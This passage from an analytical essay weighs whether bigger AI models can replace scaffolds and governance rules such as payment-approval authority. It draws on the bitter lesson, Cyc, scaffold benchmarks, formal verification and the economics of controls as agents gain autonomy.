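where *K* is the number of models, ρ is here the share of pairs that exchange useful information, and η is a positive constant. Any team that communicates therefore gets a bonus by assumption. In an illustration by Baciak and colleagues, three models with 12 billion parameters between them score 0.82 and a single model with 400 billion scores 0.46. The large model gets no bonus, although a company could just as easily run several copies of it as a team. They acknowledge that real-world confirmation of the claim about small models is "still emerging", and that one of their main examples, Claude Code, runs on a frontier-scale model.

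Experiments support replacement on narrower grounds. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, GPT-5.4-mini averaged 0.488 across four benchmarks without a scaffold. With the best scaffold a stronger model wrote for it, it outperformed GPT-5.4 without a scaffold on all four. It scored 100 percent on one test where the scaffold could turn the reasoning into fixed steps. Where the reasoning was harder to reduce to steps, a scaffold based on human ideas did better than the automatic one. Because the larger model had no scaffold, the result doesn't show that the smaller one would win if both had the same help.

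Review can also narrow the gap between small and large models. When GPT-4o filtered the answers of Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B to a set of moderately easy maths problems, the larger model's lead fell from 10.3 points to 2.5. But in both experiments a strong model wrote the scaffold or checked the answers, so a company that uses a small model this way is still paying for some scale, though perhaps only once or for part of each task.

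This is consistent with Yonyou's own tests on graph questions, in which specialised training mattered far more than an eightfold increase in model size. A small model can replace a large one on a narrow task with plenty of examples or a fixed sequence of steps. It is less suited to requests that nobody anticipated in training. Fine-tuning is also a poor way to teach a model a company's list of approvers, because the company would have to retrain the model after every reorganisation.

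### The Bitter Lesson

Another argument for scale is historical. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that AI researchers keep building their own knowledge into their systems, which helps at first, but progress then levels off and general methods that use far more computation outperform those systems. The chess program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied more on massive search than on human strategy. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that contained knowledge of words and phonemes. Sutton attributes this pattern to the falling cost of computation, which lets search and learning keep improving, while hand-built knowledge grows only as fast as people can write it.

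In the 1980s, companies began to use expert systems widely. These programs applied rules that developers had drawn from human specialists. Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, traced systems from a 1987 catalogue by telephone and found that only about a third were still thriving in 1992. Most of the others had fallen into disuse or been abandoned. Many systems were short-lived because users didn't accept them, developers left, maintenance proved difficult or companies changed their priorities, not because of technical or economic failure. Learning systems did not simply outperform them. The lesson for anyone building an ontology is the danger of weak institutional governance, such as having nobody responsible for keeping the rules up to date.

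Cyc is a better example for Sutton. Douglas Lenat started the project in 1984 to write down common sense by hand, such as that people have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still peanut butter, while half a table is not a table (Lenat, 1995). *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) quotes a history by Yuxi Liu, who estimates that the project used $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work to produce about 30 million assertions, without the breakthrough Lenat kept predicting. Lenat thought textbooks and encyclopedias were unlikely to state such facts, but language models have since learned a great deal of common sense from text.

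When Cyc went on sale, its users also needed knowledge specific to each client. According to MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 years worth of knowledge finally goes to work* (2016), staff interviewed a client's experts and read its documents before using the system. In one case, Cyc flagged possible insider dealing because an organisational chart showed that two people had once sat next to each other. This required both the general rule that people who sit together know each other and the local fact of who sat where. A modern language model could supply the rule, but someone would still have to give it the chart.

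The same distinction applies to chess. The programmers of the 1997 program wrote the rules of the game, such as how a bishop moves, into the software, and search found good moves within those rules. Sutton's examples suggest that hand-written advice about how to do a task well will lose its value, but they give much less reason to expect this of a rule that defines which actions are allowed.

### Whether scaffolds matter less as models improve

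If the bitter lesson applies to agents, the benefit of an elaborate scaffold should shrink with each generation of models. It has shrunk on one familiar type of task, fixing reported software faults. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6 and 53.6 percent depending on the scaffold, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2 and 77.6 percent. The range for the newer models covers only three scaffolds, compared with six for the older model, which may explain part of the difference.

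*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the same scaffolds across models. The OpenHands scaffold added 13.6 points over a minimal scaffold with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 5.5 points with Claude 4 Sonnet. Less room to improve does not fully explain the decline, because the share of otherwise failed tasks that OpenHands fixed also fell, from 29 percent to 16 percent. In the paper's own experiment on 300 repairs, the lead of the elaborate scaffold OpenCode fell from 6 points (18 tasks) with Qwen3-Max to 2.7 points (eight tasks) with Qwen3.7-Max, a drop that could easily be chance.

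The pattern reversed when agents had to recreate whole programs from scratch. Only the newest models consistently benefited from OpenCode, which added 8.8 points for Qwen3.7-Max. Weaker models couldn't make good use of the extra tools. Hu and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained recent models specifically on software repairs, so these models would need less help with that work.

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) predicted before collecting data that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold when answering general research questions, but the results contradicted this. On the harder questions, the choice among three scaffolds changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by 28 points, or by 14 if runs affected by a software fault count as failures. GPT-5.5's accuracy changed by only 6 points, so the effect depended more on the model's maker than on its strength. One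 scaffold had different web tools from the other two, which may explain part of the gaps.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, tested much smaller models, from 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters, and could not establish whether scaffolds matter more or less as models grow. Their own scaffold had the highest average score at every size, on tasks they had designed. Across all five scaffolds, 127 of 357 runs left none of the required files, and 85 of those runs ended normally, as if the work were finished. Yet switching off checks for missing files in their own scaffold made no clear difference to its scores. A rule that stopped the agent from repeating itself mattered far more to the smallest model. These small models needed help finishing the task more than they needed checks on whether it was finished.

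So a company can't assume that its scaffold will become unnecessary, particularly for open-ended work. But these tests all measured how well agents completed tasks, and none included a rule about who has authority to approve the result.

### Who can approve a payment today

Making a model larger cannot make up for missing information about who has authority. Suppose two companies look identical to an outsider, but at one Li can approve a claim for 42,000 yuan, and at the other only Wang can. A model given only public facts and the contents of the claim has no basis for answering differently at the two companies. If it always answers Li, it will always be wrong at the second. With *n* equally likely approvers, a model without this information can be right at most one time in *n* on average, whatever its size.

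Access to company records helps but may not be enough. If Li approved the last 200 claims and the board withdrew Li's approval authority this morning, the records still suggest that Li has it. Past approvals are evidence about who had authority, but the board's decision determines who has it now. As Zhu and colleagues write, an access scope "cannot be inferred from statistical patterns".

The model only needs the board's decision in its input, however, and a stronger model with access to search is more likely to find the notice announcing it. Scale can therefore replace some of the work of collecting and encoding rules, which is one of the main burdens of an ontology, but it cannot replace the board's decision or guarantee that the agent follows it.

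Zhu and colleagues' design also depends on scale. Their system, LOM-action, can pass work to the most capable models as approved tools, and they expect its abilities to improve as those models do. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that trustworthiness is not a property of scale, unless trustworthiness has nothing to do with how well the system does its work.

### Cheaper controls

Better models can also make governance cheaper. One example is formal verification, which uses a mathematical proof to show that a program has a stated property. Specialists take a long time to write these proofs by hand, so a model that could write them would let more companies afford formal verification.

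A separate program checks every step of a proof and rejects any that doesn't follow, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it. This differs from asking one model to review another. The weak point is the statement to be proved. A company could ask for a proof that its payment software never releases more than 20,000 yuan without an approval, but the proof would not show that 20,000 is the right limit or that the approver read the claim. Proofs are also possible only for requirements that people can state precisely, so governance is likely to become cheaper for those first.

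Lower costs can make a control worth having even when it prevents fewer errors. In the earlier example, review that corrects 60 percent of errors prevents 12 mistakes per 100 claims with the small model and three with the large one. If automated checks corrected the same share and each mistake cost $500, the checks would save $6,000 with the small model and $1,500 with the large one. Suppose the checks cost $8,000 to write and maintain by hand, but only $1,000 if the large model does the work. The company would then adopt them only with the large model. Buying more scale would lead it to buy more governance, even though the two are substitutes in preventing errors.

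### More autonomy and costlier errors

People also give better models more freedom to act. Baciak and colleagues cite Anthropic's usage data for Claude Code, in which the longest stretches of work without human intervention grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that both users' growing confidence and better models contributed.

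Autonomy can make controls more valuable even as errors become rarer. A control that prevents a share *d* of errors saves

*V* = *n* × *e* × *d* × *L*

where *n* is the number of decisions, *e* is the error rate and *L* is the average cost of an error. An agent that only drafts payments might get 5 percent wrong at a cost of $20 each, mostly in staff time. Its successor gets only 0.5 percent wrong, so the company lets it release payments itself, and the average error now costs $1,000. Over 1,000 decisions, a control that stops 60 percent of errors would save $600 with the first agent and $3,000 with the second. The two inputs have become complements because the cost of an error grew by more than the error rate fell.

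A company could avoid this by still limiting the better model to drafting payments. But a person would then still have to release every payment, so the company would give up much of the saving that made the model attractive.
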